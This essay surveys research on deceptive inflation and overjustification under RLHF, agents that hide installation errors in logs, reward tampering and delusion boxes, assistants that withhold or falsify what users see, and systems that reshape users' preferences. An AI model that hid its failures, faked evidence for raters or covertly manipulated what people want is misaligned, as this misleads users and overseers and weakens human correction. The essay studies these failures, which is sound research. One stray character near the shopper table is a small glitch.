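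A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next. Spending the full hour on last week's work would give the adviser a better idea of how much the student had done, but leave no time for planning.

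The formal definition of overjustification covers some behaviour that the name doesn't suit. At q = 0.1, the woman badly underrates successful clean-ups because she takes nearly every clean view for a fake. An assistant trained on her feedback does nothing. She correctly believes this, so her underestimation error falls from 3.78 to zero, which counts as overjustification even though the assistant isn't justifying anything. Filtering at q = 0.8 is deceptive inflation, but it also counts as overjustification because it removes the slight doubt she would have felt about a real clean-up.

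### The theorem

The main result of Lang and colleagues, Theorem 4.5, compares two policies. One maximizes true return but not apparent return, and the other, which standard RLHF would select, maximizes apparent return but not true return. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The theorem assumes that each state of the world produces exactly one observation, though different states may produce the same one. Like the training result, it also assumes that the rater's choices follow the formula above, that she gives unlimited comparisons, and that the learning system treats her as having seen everything.

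The proof is short. For any course of events, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. This is also true of the averages for a whole policy:

average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent return − true return

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so the difference between its apparent and true returns is larger. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the RLHF policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal one. If it has more overestimation, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its apparent return is also higher. If it has less underestimation, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its true return is also lower. In the river example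 at q = 0.8, the difference is 0.76 for paying the contractor and 5.6 for filtering.

Much of this follows from the definitions, and the proof doesn't show how large the errors will be or how often RLHF picks a bad policy. If the behaviour that looks best is also the best, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is useful because it shows that a system can't lose true return by favouring appearances without also changing people's errors about it.

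Lang and colleagues consider the assumption about the rater optimistic, because real people are less consistent than the formula implies and don't calculate an expected return over every possible history of the world. The researchers therefore expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. A system in their model can also be rewarded for hiding things it didn't cause. In one of their examples, an attempt sometimes begins in a very bad state by chance, and the trained policy gives up some real value to make the starting state look better. An assistant might likewise have a reason to hide the sewage that a storm washed into the river overnight.

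### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on such cards. The person judging the agent sees only a log file. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to the installation command. A failed CUDA installation then leaves no trace in the log, though a successful one still leaves a success message.

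Installing the drivers alone is worth 1 to her, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. If the agent tries to install CUDA and fails, the total is −4, or −5 if it hides the failure, because she dislikes not being told. When the log shows only the drivers, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA and hid a failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the expected value to her is −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible error.

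If a CUDA installation has a 50% chance of working, an agent that logs its errors has a true and apparent return of 3.5. An agent that hides them has a true return of 3 but an apparent return of 4.5, so RLHF selects it. This changes only if the human evaluator believes a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance of hiding a failure, because she then rates a silent log below a logged failure.

Suspicion works for the CUDA installation because the agent can hide a failure but can't fake a success. The log shows a success message only if the installation succeeded. Suspicion didn't work for the river because the assistant with the glasses can fake the evidence of success, so doubting that evidence penalizes a real clean-up as well as a fake one.

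But suspicion can also backfire in the software example. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The agent should then install the drivers and stop, for a true return of 1. If the person assigns a 90% probability to a hidden failure whenever the log shows nothing about CUDA, she estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. An agent trained on her feedback will instead let her see it attempt an installation that is likely to fail, for a true and apparent return of −2.5. It does this to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is overjustification in both the ordinary and the formal sense.

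A variation shows that a system can make its performance look better than it is without suppressing anything. The agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work whose installer logs only errors by default. A silent log may therefore mean that NumPy installed without trouble or that the agent never tried to install it. The best policy is to try to install NumPy with the default settings. If the person is too quick to take silence as a sign of success, RLHF selects an agent that skips NumPy and lets her assume it is installed. If she is too doubtful of silence, RLHF selects one that fills the log with details she doesn't want to read.

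To check the calculations, Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of a simulated person and computed the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the predictions were correct in all but four settings. These results confirm the arithmetic in tiny environments, but finding out how often real assistants behave this way requires experiments on language models.

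### Delusion boxes and tampered inputs

The worry that a system might fake the evidence behind its own score predates chat assistants. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device that all of an agent's observations pass through before reaching the agent. The agent can leave the box alone and see what its surroundings send, or reprogram the box and see whatever the new program outputs.

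They considered four idealised agents. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. They argue that an agent that could earn an average of 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is more than two-thirds confident that the box exists. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain sequence makes the box display that sequence. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from messages it wrote itself.

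No computer could run these agents exactly, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though formal in style, are not complete proofs.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the delusion box as a case of RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. In its example, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area, and the reward function counts the diamonds in a camera view of four squares. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It earns the most by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

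In these examples the agent falsifies its own observations, whereas the assistant falsifies the woman's, which makes the incentive stronger. An agent that covers its own camera with pictures has a reason not to, because it can no longer see where the real diamonds are. As Everitt and colleagues note, this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function use different observations. The assistant can keep an accurate record of the water while making it look blue to her. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it would learn less by using it, but an assistant can filter someone else's view without learning any less.

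Everitt and colleagues define tampering as changing the relationship between the relevant facts and the reward function's input beyond its intended range. Some variation is harmless, as when an agent turns its head and the camera shows something else. A display presumably stays within the intended range when it brightens a dark path, but not when it recolours dirty water. The limit is less clear for summaries and selections, because nobody specifies in advance which facts a good summary may leave out.

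Deceptive inflation doesn't require tampering. The agent that skips NumPy leaves the log and the installer unchanged, and it gets credit because the person draws the wrong conclusion from them. A developer who protected every sensor and log file from tampering would still have trained that agent to skip the work.

### Raters who know what the system does

Someone who knows that her assistant filters her view of rivers won't be impressed when one looks clean. This is an objection to the whole model, because the problem comes from mistaken beliefs, and people can learn to correct them. Lang and colleagues prove that the objection holds in an extreme case. If the person knows the system's policy exactly, understands how the world works and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the policy's average apparent return equals its true return.

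She may still be wrong about a particular walk along the river, but her errors cancel because a perfect reasoner's beliefs, averaged over everything she might see, match how often each thing really happens. If she knows that the assistant always filters, she correctly values a clean view at −1. If she knows that it always pays the contractor, she values a clean view at 6 and a dirty one at −4, which averages to the true value of 2. Lang and colleagues remark that she could work out the expected return from the policy alone, without looking.

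They call these conditions unrealistic, and the river example shows how much depends on her knowing exactly which policy the assistant follows. The equality holds for the policy she knows about, but training compares that policy with alternatives. Suppose the assistant has always paid the contractor, and she knows this. She then values every clean view at 6, and a system trained on those ratings would score higher if it started filtering. Suppose she then learns that it now always filters. She values every clean view at −1, and if she takes a dirty river to mean that the assistant did nothing, training selects doing nothing. She was right about the assistant's current policy both times, but her feedback didn't lead it to clean the river in either case. For her feedback to do so, her beliefs would have to change to match each policy under consideration before she rated its results.

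Raters' beliefs do affect their feedback, but there is little reason to think those beliefs are so exact. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. It also describes how a rater who wrongly expects an agent to act perfectly after training could choose the wrong path for it, one along which it will make mistakes. If priming can shift people's ratings, an assistant that talks to someone every day may be able to shift them too. Lang and colleagues treat how a person interprets what she sees as fixed, but the woman learns much of what she believes about her assistant's behaviour from the assistant itself, so it might raise q as well as benefit from it.

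## Why an assistant with the right goals may still hide information

In Lang and colleagues' model, an assistant learns to filter what the woman sees because training rewards it for what she believes about the river. Rewarding it for the true return instead would not always prevent this, because even an assistant with exactly her goals will sometimes achieve them best by showing her less than it could.

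### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to formalise such a goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. She knows what she wants and the system doesn't, so the system has to infer it from what she does, and her thumbs-up is useful to the system only as evidence of what she wants.

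Sharing a reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of their examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot assumed she had simply made what she valued more, and had started with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, it would estimate a paperclip's value at 0.75 and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

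Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant this way to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible structures its partner had in mind. It cut a simulated partner's building actions from 200 to 158, and human players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", because performance depends on the true reward rather than on feedback. They are right about faking results to win approval, but in their game both players can see the blocks and only the plan of the house is hidden, so the assistant sees nothing that the human can't. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also treated the human as a "full information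 agent", which made the games much easier to solve. This assumption doesn't fit the woman by the river, who gets her water reports through her assistant.

### When neither side sees everything

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption. In this version, each player receives separate observations, and the assistant's actions can affect what the person observes. The person and the assistant still share one reward.

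In an example that reverses the case of the hidden error message, an assistant is about to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation has a 50% chance of working. The user must then decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she should not run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its own failures.

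To say when an assistant is obstructing information, Emmons and colleagues borrow a comparison of signals that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s. One signal is less informative than another if someone who had the better signal could produce the worse one without knowing anything more about the world, while the reverse is impossible. From a table of monthly readings, anyone can write "water quality was good in most months", but nobody can recover the table from the sentence. Formally, let P(· | s) and Q(· | s) be the probabilities of each observation under two signals when the world is in state s. Q is at most as informative as P if there is a rule F, which may involve chance, such that for every state s:

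if X follows P(· | s), then F(X) follows Q(· | s)

The same F has to work in every state, because the person applying it doesn't know which state she is in. Many signals can't be ranked against each other. For example, a report on bacteria and a report on heavy metals each contain information that the other lacks.

An assistant engages in *observation interference* when it takes one action although another was available that would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a strictly more informative observation. If the assistant spends money on the contractor instead of on a laboratory test, it isn't interfering, because the two choices affect the river differently. It is interfering if it makes the glasses show clear water whatever the river looks like, when leaving them alone would have cost the same.

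Under this definition, a display that always swapped brown and blue would not count as interference, because a wearer who knew about the swap could undo it. Blackwell's comparison measures how informative a signal is to someone who knows how to read it, so a display can mislead everyone else without counting as interference.

### Hiding the options that won't work

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that observes nothing beyond what the user observes never needs to interfere, but an assistant with private information may need to. In their example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The assistant can see which ones are compatible, but she can't. It can delete any versions from the list before she picks one. She gets 1 if her choice works and 0 otherwise.

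The assistant's best policy is to delete every incompatible version from the list, because whatever the user picks will then work. If it showed her all the versions, she would have to guess, and with one compatible version out of four she would be right a quarter of the time. She can choose from the shortened list as if it were complete, so she doesn't need to know about the deletions to benefit from them.

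The assistant hides versions only because it has no other way to tell the user what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that if it can send her unlimited messages, there is always an optimal solution in which it doesn't interfere. For example, it could show the whole list and mark the versions that work. A chat assistant can do this, but the theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she can understand and act on them. A person who must read forty compatibility warnings before each installation might reasonably prefer the short list.

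### The value of information

The need to hide information seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, which is that more information never makes a single rational decision-maker worse off on average. She can always ignore it and choose as she would have without it.

The contradiction disappears when we compare *policies* instead of single actions. Deleting version 7 from a list, considered alone, only removes information. But if the user knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn something about compatibility from the shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore define a second kind of interference, in which the person learns less under the assistant's whole rule of behaviour at a given step than she would have under another rule with the same effects. The deletions are interference only under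 the first definition.

They then prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, without interference of the second kind. If an optimal assistant's rule can be replaced by a more informative one with the same effects, the new rule is also optimal, because the person can discard the extra information and act as before. Such replacements might go on forever, so the proof uses an optimal rule that leaves the least uncertainty about the state of the world, measured by entropy, of all the optimal rules at a given step. No other rule with the same effects can be more informative, because it would also be optimal and would leave less uncertainty.

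Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found the same pattern in games where an assistant can act at once or wait for a person's approval. If both sides play optimally, more informative observations never lower the payoff. But if the person ignores what she could learn from the assistant's decision to wait, such observations can lower it, which may give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed. The second case is probably more realistic. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two about the other players.

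Finding an optimal pair is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the game began. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact method for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty, because general planning is still too slow to run during an interaction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient learning method can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best joint policy would earn in its version of the game. A real assistant and its user may therefore never reach the solution in which the assistant has no need to hide information.

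### Showing a false choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere to find out what someone wants. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user picks one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Later it will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Getting that choice right is worth 10, while the present choice is worth at most 1.

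Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines. If the assistant shows them accurately, she picks her favourite brand and earns 1, but her choice doesn't help the assistant with the later decision. If it then guesses with even odds, the total averages 6. The assistant could instead make one machine look like a GPU machine. She would choose according to her strong preference, and the assistant could use that to get the later choice right and earn at least 10. This is more troubling than shortening the list, because the assistant shows her something false. In the river example, it might invent a contractor's quote to see whether she cares more about the fish or the swimmers.

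She could make the trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code, for example by picking the first machine if she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to agree on the code beforehand and then ignore her own preference between the machines in front of her. The obvious alternative is for the assistant to ask her, and they prove that two-way communication removes the need for interference, even if the person takes what she sees at face value and picks the best immediate outcome. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough, because she has the information it lacks.

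Asking is harder than the theorem assumes. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions would become a nuisance if it asked about each one. *Should I State or Should I Show?* also reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences better through choices than in words. An assistant might therefore learn more from a well-designed choice than from a question, though it could still say that the choice was hypothetical.

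### Making a decision easier

The remaining incentive comes from human error. For example, a user must choose between two flags, or settings, for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4.

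A perfect reasoner would choose correctly either way. Emmons and colleagues assume instead that she follows the same kind of rule as the rater in RLHF, so she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With β = 1:

| What she reads | Value of the better flag to her | Chance she picks it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
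| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The two manual cases average 3.86, slightly less than the summary. Neither side has private information, so better communication wouldn't remove the incentive. The incentive disappears if she never makes mistakes, because she then does equally well with either page.

The example supports short summaries less than it appears to. Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to the manual being more complicated and easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. She errs after reading the manual because it sometimes shows that the choice hardly matters. The gain from hiding the manual is under 2%, and it depends on her already being fairly reliable. At β = 0.1, when she chooses only a little better than at random, the manual is better for her, by 2.60 to 2.39. People do get lost in long documents, but showing that this justifies hiding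 them would require a different model or an experiment with readers.

### How much to hide

An assistant that hides options to convey what it knows may also keep the person from using what they know about those options. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a shopper choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper sees the first quality, while the assistant sees the second quality for some of the products. The assistant hides the products it expects to be worst on the second quality, and the shopper picks among the rest using only the first.

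For a shopper who always picks the visible product with the highest first quality, the average payoffs follow from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Assistant knows nothing | Assistant knows the second quality of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An assistant that knows nothing can only do harm by hiding products. A fully informed assistant should hide two or three, because hiding四 four would make no use of what the shopper knows. If the assistant and the shopper could pool their information, they would average 1.48, so even the best filter is a poor substitute for telling her what the assistant knows.

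The simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, show the same pattern for shoppers who make mistakes. The more the assistant knew, the more hiding information helped. When it knew the second quality of two products and the shopper chose almost at random, the best strategy was to hide four of the five products, which left the choice to the assistant. This helps the shopper within the game, but it depends on the assistant being right about how bad she is at choosing. An assistant that underestimated its user would take over decisions that she could have made better. The simulated shoppers followed a formula, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

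### What she has to know about the assistant

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because hiding information does not always lead to false beliefs. If a person knows how the game works and what policy the assistant follows, she can take into account what it might hide. She will be less certain, but her beliefs will stay *calibrated*, meaning that things she considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

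Suppose the river is dirty in half of all months, the laboratory fails to send a report one month in five regardless of the water's condition, and the assistant withholds every report of dirty water. If no report arrives one month and the woman knows the assistant's policy, she can work out that there is an 83% chance the river is dirty. If she thinks the assistant passes on everything, she will blame the laboratory and still put the chance at 50%.

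Emmons and colleagues show that she doesn't need full knowledge of the assistant's policy if she has a calibrated prior over its possible policies. If half of all such assistants withhold bad reports and she knows this, she should put the chance of a dirty river at 75%, and the river will be dirty for about that share of users in her position. But few people know what proportion of assistants like theirs withhold bad reports. The user with the shortened CUDA list did well without knowing the policy, but she may now believe that the missing versions don't exist, and say so to a colleague whose machine needs one of them.

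So an auditor who finds that an assistant withheld something hasn't shown that it has bad goals, and a developer who gives an assistant the right goals can't assume that it will disclose everything. The auditor would learn more by checking whether the assistant could easily have told the user what it knew, or asked what she wanted. When both are easy, a well-meaning assistant no longer has the first two reasons to interfere.

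Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when interference occurs and let them override it. For the CUDA list, a note that the assistant has hidden some incompatible versions would leave the choice as easy as before. For the two computers, a similar note would reveal that the GPU machine wasn't real. The user would go back to choosing between AMD and Intel, and the assistant would have to ask her for the information it was trying to get.

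## When an AI changes what people want

In the models of Lang and colleagues and of Emmons and colleagues, the assistant can change what happens to the river and what the woman sees of it, but not how much she values a clean river. Neither model covers an assistant that changes the standard she uses to judge what she sees.

### How a false picture changes the standard

A false picture can change the standard if it lasts long enough, even if nobody intends this. While the glasses show clean water, the woman has no reason to write to the council or join a clean-up, and what people do affects what they care about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points to research in which behaviour comes before a preference and helps to produce it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people came to value an option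 more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. None of this research is about rivers or smart glasses, but it makes it plausible that after ten years of clean views, the woman could take off the glasses, see the sewage and no longer much care, with the accurate information coming too late to restore her old preference.

People also give up wants that they can't satisfy. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which adjust, without a person choosing or noticing it, to what she can get. Taken literally, the fox has only changed its belief about these grapes and would still enjoy sweet ones. A fox that lost its taste for grapes would be a purer case. Either way, someone who measured the fox's welfare by its present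 preferences would conclude that it loses nothing by going without. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires.

An AI system can also change what people want by restricting their options. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a robot that makes soup with a human partner in a video game. The partner cares about the score, but also enjoys one of two jobs, carrying onions or carrying plates. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. The example assumes that doing a job makes him like it more. If the robot's reward is his enjoyment, it can make him like carrying onions without giving him any false beliefs, by blocking the plates until he gives up and carries onions instead. He starts with no liking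 for the job, but his liking reaches half its maximum after one onion and seven-eighths after three.

### Permissible change and manipulation

Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They offer considerations rather than a formal test, and rely on two kinds of preferences about preferences. A *meta-preference* is a preference about what to want, such as a person's wish to be rid of their racist instincts. A *preference-change preference* is about how wants should form. The woman might not mind caring less about the river as she gets older, but still object to an assistant causing this without her knowledge.

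Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that covert influence is wrong because it leaves a person unable to understand correctly why she wants what she wants. Induced addiction also fails this test, while learning and character planning pass. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice.

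Ten years of wearing the glasses would fail both tests, since the woman may attribute her indifference to age and never think of the display. An open argument that the money would do more good in a hospital could leave her just as indifferent and still pass, because she knows that someone is trying to persuade her and can answer back. Her meta-preferences offer only limited protection, because an assistant that can change what she wants may also be able to change what she would like to want.

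### A model in which the standard changes

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of such cases. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and a fixed reward function scores the step. A *Dynamic Reward MDP* adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes everything in her that affects how she evaluates events, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition rule covers both the world and the person:

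T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person's cognitive state changes from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so an event that gets a high reward under her current cognitive state might have gotten a low one under last year's.

Combining beliefs and preferences in one variable makes it harder to tell whether an AI has changed what a person believes or what she wants. Carroll and colleagues combine them because existing methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate the two. Such a method might conclude from a weak chess player's moves that he wants to lose. They agree that a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in what someone wants, and suggest that a developer could score events as the person would if her beliefs were correct. That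 would address the case of the doctored water reports, but not the case of a woman who knows all the facts and has stopped caring.

In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his old self. He scores the first exposure at −100, because he is still his old self when it arrives, and each later one at +100. Over H steps, constant exposure earns

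−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Whether exposure scores higher than leaving Bob alone depends on how he rates being left alone. In a second example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical, doing nothing scores 10 by the original standard and −100 by the new one. With those numbers, leaving Bob alone scores 10 per step, which is better than exposure over two steps (20 against 0) but worse over three (30 against 100). If doing nothing scored 0 by his original standard, the two policies would tie over two steps and exposure would still score higher from three onwards.

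The ranking also depends on which Bob does the scoring. Over ten steps the totals are:

| Who scores the ten steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every standard that the person could come to have. Concluding that Bob gains from the conspiracy theories because 800 is more than 100 assumes that a point from the old Bob is worth the same as a point from the new one. It doesn't help to have the old Bob give the first exposure a much lower score because he objects to the steps that follow. The new Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

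Another example shows how adding up scores can favor an action that a person never prefers. A user scores inaction by the system at 5 and influence at 0. Being influenced makes her easier to please, and she then scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction both before and after, yet the system gets the highest total over ten steps by influencing her nine times and then stopping. This earns 185 points, compared with 50 for ten steps of inaction, because influence raises the scores she gives.

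### Eight objectives

Any training objective for such a system has to settle whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Any change that raises later scores by more than it costs | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Any change that makes her approve in retrospect | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so it converts Bob even over a single step |
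| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Keeping her as she was, or any change that serves her original aims | It obstructs real changes of mind and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Any change those selves would approve of | It gives up on helping her develop further than she would have alone, and can still reward harmful influence |
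| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | None, because her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | It rules out useful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for one step only | Any change that pays off at once | It favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Whatever that version approves of | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still move her away from that version |
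| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | Only influence that no version rates below inaction | One dissenting version can block everything except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues match some of these objectives with existing practice. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning on clicks are closest to real-time reward, because a click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, since people compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have flattered or persuaded them. It also resembles myopic reward if each answer counts as a single step. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the person giving the feedback is the user. If that person is instead a paid rater judging somebody else's conversation, the system's direct incentive is to influence the rater rather than the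 user.

Diana's example has the same mathematical structure and scores as Bob's. She is lying on the couch scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she would rather be left alone, but once she has energy, she wants the nudges. Many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories. But an objective that uses only the structure and the scores must treat Diana and Bob alike, so it will get one of them wrong. A developer could add information to tell the cases apart, but deciding which information matters is itself a moral judgement.

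### Lock-in

Judging everything by the preferences a person has at the start keeps the standard fixed even if those preferences later change. For Bob, this works if the developer learns his preferences before he has seen any conspiracy theories. If the developer learns them afterwards, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob somehow returned to his earlier preferences, the system would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not end the lock-in, because while he is a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

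Lock-in can also happen in less dramatic cases than conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot that serves a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed at first but would later have questioned. In the cooking game, the robot would stop a partner who likes only plates from carrying an onion, even if the onion would raise the score, because he might come to like carrying onions.

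Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. Suppose a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. To get him to drink two, the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his original standard, his score rises from −1 to 0. By his new standard, it is −5, because he is anxious and still falls short. Carroll and colleagues adapt a similar case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The natural shifts objective would do the same, because without the system he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

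### Shorter horizons

If the system considered only one step at a time, it would have no incentive to convert Bob, since the first exposure lowers the score by 100 and brings no immediate benefit. More generally, a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out, and it leaves less time to make up for the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for real-time reward, in deterministic cases where a person has two possible standards and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will change her, because the loss from changing her occurs once and the gain continues at every step.

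But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harms. A clickbait headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the feed less tomorrow. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may choose ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, though a longer horizon might also let a system learn to increase its reward by making viewing addictive. In one artificial example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing the user increases the system's reward for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones, so a developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 16 would miss the problem.

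A system's horizon isn't always obvious. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one recommendation at a time but was meant to increase watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a developer keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions become accurate enough, it will eventually behave like a system that plans ahead. They admit that real recommenders are more complicated, and nobody has yet established how close those recommenders come to this result.

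### Education and therapy

The constrained real-time objective comes close to a rule that an AI system should never affect what people want. Such a rule would protect Bob, but it would also stop an AI tutor from getting a student interested in chemistry. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The rule is also hard to apply, because it requires comparing people with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A news feed has to show something, so it can't do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues describe their choice of a default in the clickbait example as somewhat arbitrary.

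Their proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it selects one that couldn't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But the tired version of Diana can veto the nudge. Likewise, if a therapy client would refuse all help at his lowest point, that version of him could veto treatment he wants the rest of the time.

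Asking people afterwards whether they approve doesn't separate good influence from bad. Adults are often glad that their teachers changed them, but Bob is also glad that he was changed. Asking beforehand works better for therapy, because clients usually come for help with something they want to change. It works less well for education, because a child can't know in advance what it would be like to love chemistry.

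We can learn more from how the change happens. A good teacher's pupils know that she is trying to change how they think, and they can ask for her reasons and look them up elsewhere. A good therapist and the client agree on aims, and the client can leave. Franklin and colleagues consider facts like these relevant, but Bob's and Diana's scores include none of them. So not all influence is suspect, but there is more reason for suspicion when the assistant also controls the evidence. If it gives the woman arguments for caring less about the river while also supplying her water reports, she can't check those arguments the way a pupil can check a teacher's.

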